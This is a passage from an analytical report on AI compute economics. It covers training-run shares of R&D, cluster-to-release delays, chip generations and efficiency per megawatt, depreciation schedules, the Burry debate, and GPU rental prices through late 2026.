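| Z.ai, second half of 2024 to first half of 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for smaller experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that developers behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked for others, but Z.ai's share doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but this figure is too low because the total still includes the research costs for those models.

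These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments lose more chip time to failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs.

Serving users takes another large share of compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. According to Downing, serving customers took less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went to R&D.

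Assume that R&D used half of the 1.74 million H100e, or 870,000, and that OpenAI still spent 9.6% of its R&D compute on final training runs at the end of 2025. Those runs would then have used about 84,000 H100e on average over the year, which is the same amount of compute as about 340,000 H100e running for three months. Because the final runs for released models would have taken only about 5% of the fleet's time, an analyst who put all 1.74 million H100e into the training formula would overstate the year's final training runs about twentyfold.

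Labs inside larger companies share the parent company's compute with its other businesses. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind used 46% of Google's operating AI compute (interval 32% to 67%) and Meta Superintelligence Labs used 52% of Meta's (33% to 81%). Google also rents chips to other companies, and Meta uses many to choose the posts and advertisements its users see. Both estimates involve a lot of guesswork. SemiAnalysis, for example, attributes about 40% of Google's compute to DeepMind's training alone. Epoch AI finds that hard to reconcile with Google's statement that half goes to its cloud business, because DeepMind's consumer products and Google's other services need chips too.

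These shares can also change quickly. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected that the leading lab would use 35% of its compute for research experiments and 20% for generating training data by the end of 2027. A lab that moved in that direction could double its fleet without making its largest training run any bigger.

### From a cluster's opening to a model's release

Outsiders rarely learn when a training run ends, so the practical way to estimate the last delay is to measure the time from a cluster's opening to the release of a model trained on it. That period includes start-up, training, later refinement and safety testing, which makes it an upper limit on the time from operation to the end of the run.

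Colossus 1 is the best-documented case. Its first 100,000 chips were running in September 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that the second 100,000 were online by February 2025. xAI released Grok 3 that month and Grok 4 in July.

| Cluster | Chips available | Model | Release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, first 100,000 chips | September 2024 | Grok 3 | February 17, 2025 | about 5.5 months |
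| Colossus 1, first 100,000 chips | September 2024 | Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | about 10 months |
| Colossus 1, second 100,000 chips | by February 2025 | Grok 4 | July 9, 2025 | about 5 months |
| Meta's 100,000-H100 cluster | late 2024 | first Llama 4 models | April 5, 2025 | 3 to 6 months |
| Stargate Abilene, first chips | July 31 or September 30, 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex | February 5, 2026 | 4 to 6 months, if OpenAI used this site |

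For Grok 3, the formula gives a maximum of roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, assuming 100,000 H100s ran at 35% utilization for the five and a half months before release. The maximum would be higher if xAI added chips from the second phase as they arrived. The actual run was shorter than five and a half months, because xAI needed some of that time to start the cluster and prepare the model for release.

Grok 4 has two delay figures because xAI built it from Grok 3, using reinforcement learning on the enlarged cluster. The ten months from the first opening include all the work on Grok 3, so the five months from the expansion are a better measure of how long the additional chips took to contribute to a release. In general, only the first major model from a cluster is much use for measuring start-up time, because later ones can come out years after the opening even when nothing was delayed.

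Meta's case is less clear. It said it would train its leading models on the new cluster, but it trained Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest disclosed run of 2025, on only 32,000 H100s. Meta never released Behemoth, and a table of released models omits such runs, just as an average over completed data centers omits canceled ones.

The most recent pair is the weakest because OpenAI may not have trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, at Abilene. OpenAI said it used Nvidia's GB200 systems, which Abilene has, but CoreWeave, another OpenAI supplier, had offered the same systems since February 2025. If OpenAI used chips that had been running since then, the delay was a year.

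Roughly five months therefore seems typical for a lab that immediately uses a new cluster to train a major model, but the evidence comes from a handful of cases. This estimate is consistent with Denain and Wu's assumption that R&D spending comes about one quarter before the release it pays for. If a run lasts four months and the release follows a month later, the run begins five months before the release, but the average training dollar is spent three months before it.

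### Why training and operational compute grow at different rates

The terms in the training formula can grow at different rates. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the largest company-owned AI clusters grew by a factor of 3.0 a year between 2019 and 2025, while the largest training runs became 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplying the two gives 4.2, the same as an independent estimate of annual growth in training compute. Longer runs therefore explain why training compute grew faster than cluster performance.

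Training runs can't keep getting longer at this rate for long. After three more years of such growth, a run that lasts 90 days today would take about eight months, and its chips and methods would be out of date by the time it finished. Developers can also increase training compute faster than they add chips by giving one run a larger share of their chips, connecting several sites, or getting a one-time gain from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic.

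They may have had plenty of room to do so. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the largest clusters consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, even after allowing for 40% utilization. Part of that gap may come from rating each cluster at its fastest number format. If the runs used 16-bit arithmetic on chips that are twice as fast in 8-bit, the usable gap was closer to five times.

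Training compute can also grow more slowly than the fleet, or shrink. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of GPT, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released both models in 2025, while its power capacity was tripling. It was using most of its chips for other work, so an analyst who inferred its capacity from the size of its latest training run would have wrongly concluded that it was short of chips.

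Even that comparison is now difficult to make. Epoch AI notes that it has limited data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025, because developers have mostly stopped publishing the details. If a lab discloses only a release date, every term in the formula is an assumption. Suppose a run used between 100,000 and 500,000 H100s for 60 to 120 days at 15% to 35% utilization. The total could be from 0.8 × 10²⁶ to 18 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The top of that range is 23 times the bottom, equivalent to more than two years of growth at 4.2 times a year.

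## What new chip generations do to hardware still waiting

A chip in storage falls behind as vendors release faster ones, so the harm from a delay depends on both its length and what vendors release in the meantime.

### When each generation arrived

Nvidia plans a new AI chip every year. The actual gaps have been less regular.

| Nvidia chip | Announced | First sales | Outsold the previous chip |
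|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (Hopper) | March 2022 | August–October 2022 | by Q1 2023 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | March 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 |
| GB300 (Blackwell Ultra) | March 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 |
| Vera Rubin | named June 2024, launched January 2026 | August 2026 | not by October 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | March 2025 | planned for 2027 | – |
| Feynman | March 2025 | planned for 2028 | – |

The Hopper sales date follows from VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call, which lists the quarter to October 2025 as Hopper's 13th. The Blackwell dates come from Epoch AI's estimates of quarterly chip spending. First sales of successive generations were roughly 26, 6 and 15 months apart, so a new generation may or may not go on sale while hardware waits six months.

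Buyers switch quickly once a new chip is available. In constant dollars, spending on the H100 and H200 fell from $23 billion in the third quarter of 2024 to $0.6 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. No vendor publishes a date for volume deployment, but a lag of one quarter would put it around the second quarter of 2025 for the GB200 and the fourth quarter for the GB300. The faulty GB200 racks probably delayed that chip's deployment somewhat further.

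Rubin is now the main threat to the value of Blackwell chips in storage. Nvidia said in August 2026 that Rubin was in full production, and the first complete racks brought in revenue that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Sales in the quarter to October 25 matched the $20 billion forecast, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. Those sales made up about 19% of Nvidia's data center revenue.

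Some of these racks are already running. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) lists CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius as operators, but notes that Nvidia didn't disclose how many it shipped or an average price. Without a price, analysts can't convert the $20 billion into a number of chips, the way they did for Blackwell.

*What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that hyperscalers brought Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. The figure covers only the earliest installations, and Kerravala doesn't specify which event starts the month, so it doesn't show that the deployment lag is generally shorter than the usual estimate of three months.

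Rubin Ultra's release date is less certain. In July, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026) reported rumors that Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 racks would slip from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia did not address the rumors, but in November it called its roadmap "on track", and Kerravala still lists Rubin Ultra for 2027. The rumors and the 2027 date could both be right if the chip first ships in a different rack. A delay would benefit anyone holding Rubin hardware in a warehouse, because its replacement would arrive later.

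Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers, so their "sales" here are purchases from manufacturing partners. Google announced the TPU v6e in May 2024 and started buying it that summer. Its spending on the chip peaked a year later and then nearly halved in one quarter, after Google had announced the TPU v7 in April 2025. Amazon announced Trainium2 in November 2023 and was still buying more of it each quarter at the end of 2025, when it launched Trainium3. The average chip shipped can also get faster without a clean break between generations. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the performance of the average TPU Broadcom shipped rose from about 2.1 H100e in the second quarter of 2026 to 2.5 in the third.

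### Computing capacity per megawatt

Where power is limited, a site's capacity depends on how much computing its chips do per megawatt. In the table, IT power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by servers and network equipment.

| Chip | IT power per chip | H100e per chip | H100e per MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 926 W | 0.32 | 340 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 690 |
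| Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 750 |
| GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |
| GB300 | 2,216 W | 2.53 | 1,140 |
| Rubin | 4,180 W (assumed) | 8.8 | 2,100 |

The power figures, except Rubin's, come from Epoch AI or follow from its server data. The speeds of the A100, GB300 and Rubin come from Nvidia's data sheets, which list an 8-bit peak of 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a Rubin GPU. Rubin's power figure is based on the assumption that each GPU needs twice the IT power of a GB200 GPU. If it needs less, a megawatt of Rubins supplies more than 2,100 H100e.

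Google's TPUs from the v5 generation onward average about 1,009 H100e per megawatt. According to their data sheets, the TPU v7 provides 2.3 H100e and Trainium3 provides 1.3, but neither Google nor Amazon publishes the power figures needed for a fair comparison with the table.

Peak 8-bit speed understates some of these upgrades. The H200 has 76% more memory than the H100 but the same peak 8-bit speed, so it counts as one H100e. The GB300 looks slightly worse than the GB200, because it uses more power for the same 8-bit speed. Its main gain is in 4-bit arithmetic, where it is 1.5 times as fast. Epoch AI's measure of price-performance multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits it handles, and on that measure the GB300 offers 32% more per dollar than the GB200.

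The difference can be larger for serving users. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times. The average H100e therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for this work. If the gain came from new hardware rather than better software, older chips fall behind newer ones faster than the H100e figures suggest. For training, those figures can instead overstate the advantage of newer chips until engineers adapt their software to them.

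### The fall in replacement value

Waiting can lower hardware's resale or replacement value, reduce or delay the work it does, and shrink its share of the world's compute.

Replacement value is what it would cost to buy the same performance new. If performance per dollar improves by a fraction r each year, hardware that waits t years keeps this share of its value:

remaining value = 1 / (1 + r)^t

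If chips improve by 30% a year, hardware that waits six months keeps 1 / 1.3^0.5, or 0.88, of its replacement value, so it loses about 12% before it is used. On $1 billion of chips, that is about $123 million, roughly three times the interest CoreWeave would pay on the same sum over six months.

Performance per dollar has recently improved by more than 30% a year. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%.

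| Wait | Loss at 30% a year | Loss at 49% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6% | 9% |
| 6 months | 12% | 18% |
| 12 months | 23% | 33% |

These smooth rates average over large jumps. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell. A six-month wait would have reduced the hardware's replacement value by about 3% in the slow period and 29% in the fast one.

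A chip's replacement value can differ widely from its market price. An H100 cost $28,000 in 2024. Once buyers could get a GB200 GPU for about $37,200, the same 8-bit performance cost only $14,700, or 47% less. Yet Epoch AI puts the price of a new H100 in 2025 at $26,000, a fall of just 7%. Some buyers evidently had reasons to pay more than replacement value, such as a shortage of GB200s or a building that could not hold them. But H100 sales were collapsing, so the $26,000 price covers a shrinking number of deals, and an owner selling tens of thousands of chips might not have got it.

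### Whether the lost work is gone or postponed

An idle chip also does no work. Whether that work is lost for good depends on what will eventually end the chip's life.

Suppose a chip wears out after five years of use. Starting it six months late doesn't reduce the hours its owner gets from it, because it also wears out six months later. But if the owner will retire it on a set date, five years after purchase, the same delay cuts its working life by six months, or 10%.

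Hardware that sits waiting can lose a larger share of its value than of its working hours. If computing gets cheaper as fast as chips improve, a chip's first hours of work are worth the most. The last row of the table uses an improvement rate of 30% a year.

| Effect of a six-month wait | Chip wears out with use | Chip retires on a set date |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work lost | 0% | 10% |
| Value lost if the price of computing stays constant | 0% | 10% |
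| Value lost if the price falls as chips improve | 12% | 17% |

The 12% in the last row is the same loss as the fall in replacement value, as it affects someone who uses the chip instead of selling it. Adding the two would count it twice.

AI chips seem more likely to be retired on a set date, because an operator with limited power will want the space for faster ones. Operators can delay that date, though. On the call that VectorShift summarizes, Nvidia said its installed Ampere chips, a generation launched in 2020, were still fully utilized in late 2025. If operators keep old chips running while compute is scarce, they can make up some of the hours lost at the start.

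### A smaller share of the world's compute

If the world's stock of compute grows by a factor of G each year, the share held by a fixed number of chips is multiplied by G^(−t) after t years. At the recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, the share falls by 38% in six months. A cluster of 100,000 H100e would have been about 0.24% of all the compute sold by the end of September 2026, and would be about 0.15% six months later.

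Running chips lose share at the same rate as waiting ones, but the owner of waiting chips never gets to use them while their share is highest. This matters to an AI lab that wants to train a larger model than its rivals, but a cloud company that rents out chips by the hour has little reason to care about its share as such.

The effect is severe for a lab that is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If all the hardware for a lab growing at that rate arrived six months late, the lab would have half as much compute on any given date, and half the share of total compute if its rivals were on time. If every company were six months late, nobody's share would change, so an industry-wide shortage of power could greatly reduce the available compute without changing the order of the labs.

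### When power is scarcer than chips

Suppose an operator buys enough H100s to use 100 MW of IT power, and the electricity arrives a year late. By then GB200s are on sale.

100,000,000 W / 1,453 W = about 69,000 H100s, or 69,000 H100e

100,000,000 W / 2,090 W × 2.53 = about 121,000 H100e of GB200s

If the operator installs the stored H100s, the site will have 43% less computing capacity than it would with GB200s. The site has only 100 MW, so each H100 installed uses power that could have supported 1.76 H100e of newer chips. With unlimited power, this difference would hardly matter, because the operator could run the H100s and put the GB200s somewhere else.

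Filling the site with about 48,000 GB200 GPUs would cost $1.8 billion at the price used above, before servers and networks. If the operator can't sell the H100s or use them elsewhere, that money adds only 52,000 H100e, at about $34,000 each. If the operator can sell the H100s for their replacement value of $14,700 each, the net cost falls to about $14,700 per added H100e. The case for leaving the old chips out therefore depends on whether the operator can sell or move them.

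### Why old chips may still be worth running

The comparison also assumes that the operator can get GB200s the day power becomes available, but new chips are usually hard to get at first. VectorShift's summary of the late 2025 call describes the clouds as sold out and lists power, financing, memory and chip manufacturing as constraints. Nvidia benefits from the impression that supply is short, but the price of the H100 in 2025 also suggests that it was.

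Leaving the 100 MW empty until GB200s arrive yields more total computing over the next five years than running H100s throughout, provided the GB200s arrive within 26 months. If chips improve by 30% a year and computing gets cheaper accordingly, the limit falls to about 17 months because earlier computing is worth more. Including the $1.8 billion cost of the new chips would shorten it further.

Most operators can run the H100s now and replace them when the GB200s arrive, though this requires a second installation and some downtime. If the operator already owns the H100s, this will often be better than waiting, even though the older chips use power less efficiently.

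A shortage of compute makes old chips more valuable while they run, which increases the loss from each month they spend in storage. Epoch AI thinks a "compute crunch" is probably near, especially for AI agents that work with long texts, and expects it to raise the price of access to the most capable models. If it is right, work done this year will be worth more than the smooth decline in the examples suggests.

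### Buildings designed for an earlier rack

A site with enough total power may still be unable to house the latest chips, because each rack can need more power than its halls were designed for. Nautilus Data Technologies' *GPU Density Benchmarks 2026* puts the design limit of most rented data centers built before 2023 at 8 to 12 kW per rack, and the power of a GB200 rack with 72 GPUs at 120 to 140 kW. Nautilus sells cooling systems, so it has an interest in making old buildings look inadequate, but Epoch AI's figure of 1,833 watts of server power per GPU also gives 132 kW for a 72-GPU rack.

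A hall with 1,000 rack positions of 10 kW each has 10 MW in total, enough for about 75 GB200 racks, but each position can supply only a small fraction of the power one rack needs, and air cooling cannot remove the heat. The hall could hold roughly one eight-GPU H100 server per position, since each server draws about 10.2 kW. In such a building, the alternative to using stored H100s may be an expensive refit, and the 43% disadvantage from the scarce-power example does not apply.

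In late 2022, Meta canceled several data center projects and moved to a new design that could support both AI and its other work. It recorded a charge of about $1.3 billion for the abandoned assets. A measure of deployment lag would miss the delay from this redesign, because Meta may not yet have bought any chips for the affected buildings.

Other cases are less clear. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025 and later changed the layout of part of the site. Epoch AI gives no reason for the pause, and the timing alone is not enough to count it as a mismatch between racks and buildings. Epoch AI does expect Amazon's standard building, which has no visible cooling fans, to become less viable as chips get denser.

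Companies can limit the risk by spreading their purchases over several generations. Microsoft's Satya Nadella gave this as a reason not to build many gigawatts of capacity for a single generation when he appeared on the *Dwarkesh Podcast* in November 2025. He expected each rack's power and cooling needs to be very different by the time of Rubin Ultra. The explanation is sensible, though it also suited Microsoft, which had slowed some of its construction.

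The efficiency figures above give a rough idea of what an operator gains and loses by spreading out its purchases. Suppose it has 300 MW of IT power and can either fill it all with H100s at once or install 100 MW of H100s first, 100 MW of GB200s a year later and 100 MW of Rubins a year after that.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All H100s at once | 206,000 H100e | 206,000 H100e | 206,000 H100e |
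| One generation a year | 69,000 H100e | 190,000 H100e | 401,000 H100e |

Spreading the purchases gives the operator about 7% more total computing over the three years and nearly twice the capacity at the end, but only a third as much in the first year. A lab that needs one large cluster for its next model may reasonably prefer the H100s, even if it knows exactly when the faster chips will arrive.

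## Depreciation in the accounts and in the rental market

When newer chips reduce the value of hardware in storage, the owner's profit usually doesn't show the loss. The rent those chips could earn can change from month to month, and since 2023 it has fallen steeply and then recovered.

The hyperscalers use straight-line depreciation, which divides an asset's cost evenly over its useful life. In Epoch AI's cost model, the servers and network equipment for 1 GW of IT power cost $26 billion:

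$26 billion / 6 years = $4.3 billion a year

$26 billion / 5 years = $5.2 billion a year

$26 billion / 3 years = $8.7 billion a year

The company records $26 billion of depreciation in total whichever useful life it picks. Choosing six years over three raises its pre-tax profit by $4.3 billion in each of the first three years and lowers it by the same amount in each of the next three.

### No charge while hardware waits

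Under US accounting rules, depreciation starts when an asset is in place and ready for its intended use. An installed and tested server therefore loses book value even if nobody rents it. Depreciation normally hasn't started for a server still in its crate or a rack in a hall without electricity.

Assuming a six-year life, each month of delay in putting $26 billion of servers into service postpones $361 million of depreciation. If performance per dollar improves by 30% to 49% a year, the servers' replacement value falls by about $560 million to $850 million in the first month.

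CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* shows $9.4 billion of construction in progress at the end of 2025, or 28% of the company's property and equipment before depreciation. If all of that had been servers in service with a six-year life, it would have added $1.6 billion a year to depreciation, which was $2.4 billion in 2025. The true figure would be lower because some of the $9.4 billion was for buildings.

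While a company is getting an asset ready for use, it may also add some of the interest on its debt to the asset's cost instead of recording it immediately as an expense. CoreWeave added $182 million this way in 2025, so part of what it paid to finance unfinished equipment will reduce its profits later, as depreciation.

### When a company must write hardware down

An impairment is an early write-down. A company has to test for one when something, such as a sharp fall in the market price, suggests it may not recover an asset's book value. It adds up the cash it expects the asset to bring in after running costs, without discounting later years. The company writes the asset down to its market value only if that total is below the book value.

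Suppose a company has servers in storage that cost $26 billion, would sell for $18 billion today and should bring in $30 billion over their working lives. It records no loss, because the expected income exceeds the cost. If it cut its forecast to $25 billion, it would have to write the servers down to $18 billion, an $8 billion loss. Companies also test assets as a group if they earn money together, so a profitable data center can prevent a write-down of stored servers meant for it.

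Neither CoreWeave nor any hyperscaler is known to have taken an impairment for AI chips in storage. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* report about $1.3 billion of impairments for 2025 and attribute the fourth quarter's $610 million mainly to physical stores. Meta's 2022 charge for abandoned data center projects is the closest example, but it resulted from a change in building design.

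Companies can also speed up depreciation on equipment they plan to retire. Amazon did so in late 2024, at a cost of $920 million in one quarter, according to *Amazon revises server lifespan amid AI shift, impacting 2025 earnings* (Usvyatsky, 2025). This would not apply to stored chips a company still plans to install.

### The useful lives companies choose

The table shows the server lives that companies used in their accounts for 2025.

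| Company | Useful life | Last change by the end of 2025 | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5 or 6 years | some servers cut from 6 to 5 years, January 2025 | faster technical progress, especially in AI |
| Meta | 5.5 years | raised from 5 years, January 2025 | a review of useful lives |
| Alphabet | 6 years | raised from 4 years, January 2023 | a review of useful lives |
| Microsoft | up to 6 years | raised from 4 years, July 2022 | more efficient software and better technology |
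| Oracle | 6 years | raised from 5 years, June 2024 | a review of useful lives |
| CoreWeave | 6 years | raised from 5 years, January 2023 | – |

Amazon shortened its server lives in the same month that Meta lengthened its own, and Amazon had lengthened them only a year earlier. Their fleets differ, so both could be right, but the choice involves a lot of judgment and affects profit. Amazon reports that its change added $1.4 billion to depreciation in 2025. According to Usvyatsky, the company had expected the change to reduce operating income by $0.7 billion. The higher figure includes equipment that Amazon bought during the year, which may explain the difference.

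CoreWeave's lenders also use a six-year depreciation schedule for its GPUs. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that they had negotiated straight-line depreciation with no allowance for resale value at the end.

### Burry's argument and the replies

In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against overpriced shares, argued that big technology companies were depreciating AI chips over too many years, which inflated their profits. He said Nvidia's product cycle was two to three years and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

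Nvidia replied that its customers' longer depreciation schedules reflected how long they actually used the chips. According to a Korean news report, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since described the company's hardware as a durable, productive asset in high demand for rental. Nvidia has an interest in this view because buyers would pay less for chips that lasted only three years.

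Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, gives better evidence that the hardware lasts. Google retired the P100 from its cloud nine years after the chip launched, and Microsoft retired the V100 from its cloud after eight. At one US supercomputing center, operators replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. The H100 rate is based on only two replacements, but it is far below the 9% a year that people often derive from Meta's Llama 3 training run. Zeoli points out that Meta counted interruptions rather than replacements, and that a restart fixes most memory errors.

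But Burry's complaint was mainly about economic life, and a chip that still works can be nearly worthless. The table compares the book value of $26 billion of servers with their replacement value, assuming all the equipment loses value as fast as chips improve.

| Years in service | Book value, 6-year life | Book value, 5-year life | Book value, 3-year life | Replacement value, 30% improvement a year | Replacement value, 49% improvement a year |
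|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21.7 billion | $20.8 billion | $17.3 billion | $20.0 billion | $17.4 billion |
| 3 | $13.0 billion | $10.4 billion | $0 | $11.8 billion | $7.9 billion |
| 5 | $4.3 billion | $0 | $0 | $7.0 billion | $3.5 billion |

At 30% a year, the six-year schedule follows replacement value fairly well. At 49%, closer to the recent pace, it overstates the servers' value by more than $4 billion after one year and about $5 billion after three. A three-year schedule is almost exactly right after the first year, but by the end of the third it has written off servers still worth nearly $8 billion.

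So Burry has a point about the early years, even if three years is too short for a whole working life. The early years matter most now because the hyperscalers' fleets are growing fast and most of their servers are young. Zeoli similarly argues that six years isn't too long, but that GPUs earn most of their money early and no hyperscaler's depreciation schedule reflects that.

The usual defense of long depreciation lives is that old chips move to less demanding work. An H100 that once helped train a leading model can later train smaller ones, adapt existing models or serve users. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that models anyone can download and run make older GPUs useful for longer. The argument is reasonable, though Ornn sells data on GPU prices and so has an interest in the question.

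In practice, the jobs don't always follow this order. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the newest racks are often best for serving the largest models, while H100s can still offer the best value for training. Either way, the defense depends on how much customers will pay for the less demanding work.

### What an H100 has earned

Most rental spending goes to contracts with privately negotiated prices, while providers may leave their advertised on-demand prices unchanged for months. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the average price of completed H100 rentals at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53.

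| Date | H100 rent per hour | Kind of price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $3 | one-year contract | Epoch AI |
| During 2024 | fell to the low $2s | one-year contract | Epoch AI |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | one-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | one-year contract | SemiAnalysis |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | hourly cloud rental | 정, from Ornn |
| September 7, 2026 | $3.28 | hourly cloud rental | 정, from Ornn |
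| October 16, 2026 | $2.74 | completed rentals | EconoTimes |

The one-year price fell by 43% from 2023 to October 2025, then rose by 38% in five months, which left it about a fifth below its 2023 level. The later rows measure something different, so they don't continue this series.

Other sources agree that rents rose in 2026 but differ on how much. In May, Epoch AI put the increase in GPU-hour prices at about 30% for the year so far. Carmen Li, who runs the price-data company Silicon Data, said in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that on-demand rents had risen 15% to 20%.

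SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand from AI agents and image and video generators, and to a jump in memory prices. Servers became so expensive that some operators delayed or dropped their plans, which kept new supply off the market and helped raise rents on older chips. SemiAnalysis arranges some rentals itself, so it knows this market well but also has a stake in it.

These rents allow a rough test of the depreciation schedules. At 1,453 watts each, about 688,000 H100s fit in 1 GW, so each one's share of the $26 billion is about $37,800. If customers pay for 80% of the hours in a year, the rent needed to cover depreciation is:

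| Useful life | Rent needed per hour |
|---|---|
| 6 years | $0.90 |
| 5 years | $1.08 |
| 3 years | $1.80 |

Electricity, buildings, staff and interest are additional costs. At the October 2025 low of $1.70, the rent on an H100 covered its depreciation over five or six years but not over three. At $2.35, it covered depreciation over all three periods. Burry made his argument within weeks of that low, when it looked strongest. The rents that H100s earn in their fifth and sixth years would provide a more decisive test, but nobody knows them yet.

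### Renewals and resale

Renewals are the best available guide to how much old chips will earn, and so far they favor the cloud companies. In November 2025, CoreWeave's Michael Intrator said the company had re-rented H100s from an expired contract at 95% of the original price. SemiAnalysis found in early 2026 that some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and that some renewals ran for four years. CoreWeave has also signed A100 contracts that run into 2029, nine years after that chip's launch, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*.

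A renewal price may not be a market price, however, because moving a running system to another provider takes time and money, and a customer may pay extra to stay. Cape Fear Advisors suggest checking how much the two sides depend on each other before drawing conclusions from a renewal. Microsoft, for instance, accounted for 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. Renewals also exclude chips whose customers left, so the evidence is incomplete unless someone reports what those chips earned next.

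There is much less evidence on resale prices. Owners rarely dismantle a working rack, and Cape Fear Advisors found that the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies, IREN and Nscale, prohibit them from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Li's company and its partners do sell refurbished GPUs, but there is no public price series for used H100s comparable to the rental indexes. For the largest owners, a stored chip's potential earnings are therefore a more useful measure than its resale price.

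### How a shortage hides obsolescence

The rental price of an old chip depends on how scarce computing is and on how the chip compares with newer ones. Scarcity can raise the price even as the chip falls further behind newer ones.

On September 7, 2026, an H100 cost $3.28 an hour and a B200 cost $6.75. The B200 has about 2.53 times the H100's peak speed, so its price per H100e was

$6.75 / 2.53 = $2.67

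Customers were paying 23% more for the same peak performance on the older chip. Some may have had software that ran well on H100s, but companies reportedly turned to H100s because they couldn't get enough of the newer chips. If B200s had been plentiful, few customers would have paid more than $2.67 for an H100. If B200 rents also fell to $3, the price Epoch AI assumed for 2025, the same calculation would give $1.19 for the H100, 64% below its actual price. That would still cover depreciation over six years, but it would leave only $0.29 for everything else.

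The rent gap between chip generations shows the same effect. Tunguz, an investor who follows GPU prices, reports that in November 2025 a B200 rented for $0.28 an hour more than an H200. By the second quarter of 2026 the gap was $1.80, and in Ornn's September prices it was $2.19. Rents for older chips were rising over much of this period, so an owner who looked only at those rents would have missed the widening gap.

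### If delayed capacity arrived together

The shortage could ease suddenly if many delayed buildings got power at about the same time. Earlier estimates put the world's chip sales at about 42 million H100e by the end of September 2026, with 33 million running if the deployment lag was one quarter. In the extreme case where the other 9 million all started running at once, supply would rise by 27%.

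How far rents would fall depends on how strongly customers respond to price:

| Extra compute used for each 1% cut in price | Fall in rent |
|---|---|
| 2% | 11% |
| 1% | 21% |
| 0.5% | 38% |

In early 2026, SemiAnalysis described demand as relatively insensitive to price, at least for now. That helps explain why rents rose so fast, but it also means they would fall a long way if supply jumped.

Short-term rental prices would fall first, since long contracts fix the price until they end. New data centers could also put old chips back on the market. AI labs have been renewing their contracts for H100 clusters, which keeps those chips from other customers, but they may let the contracts lapse once their larger Blackwell clusters open.

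Signs of this appeared in late November 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic returned chips to SpaceX, which then cut its Blackwell rent from $15.50 to about $11. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Brokers said some AI startups were quietly trying to offload servers they had rented, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*.

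The broader indexes had barely moved by early December. 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a Chinese financial report that draws on three of them, found only a small, one-time dip in on-demand prices. Ornn's B200 price had risen from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months. SpaceX had been charging far more than that, so its price cut is weak evidence about the market as a whole.

The same report warns that chip supply may outrun the ability of data centers to install it, leaving owners with chips that earn nothing. For a time, that would support rents on chips already running, even as more chips sat in storage. Demand could also weaken. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) points out that GPU rents rose in 2026 while the prices AI companies charge their users fell sharply. Companies can't keep paying more for compute and charging less for its output unless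 they keep getting more output from each chip.

### What waiting cost in 2024 and 2026

In this comparison, one H100 starts work on time and another starts five months late. Each begins with a one-year contract at the going rate. When the first one's contract ends, it rents at the new market price until the second one's contract ends, 17 months after the first one started.

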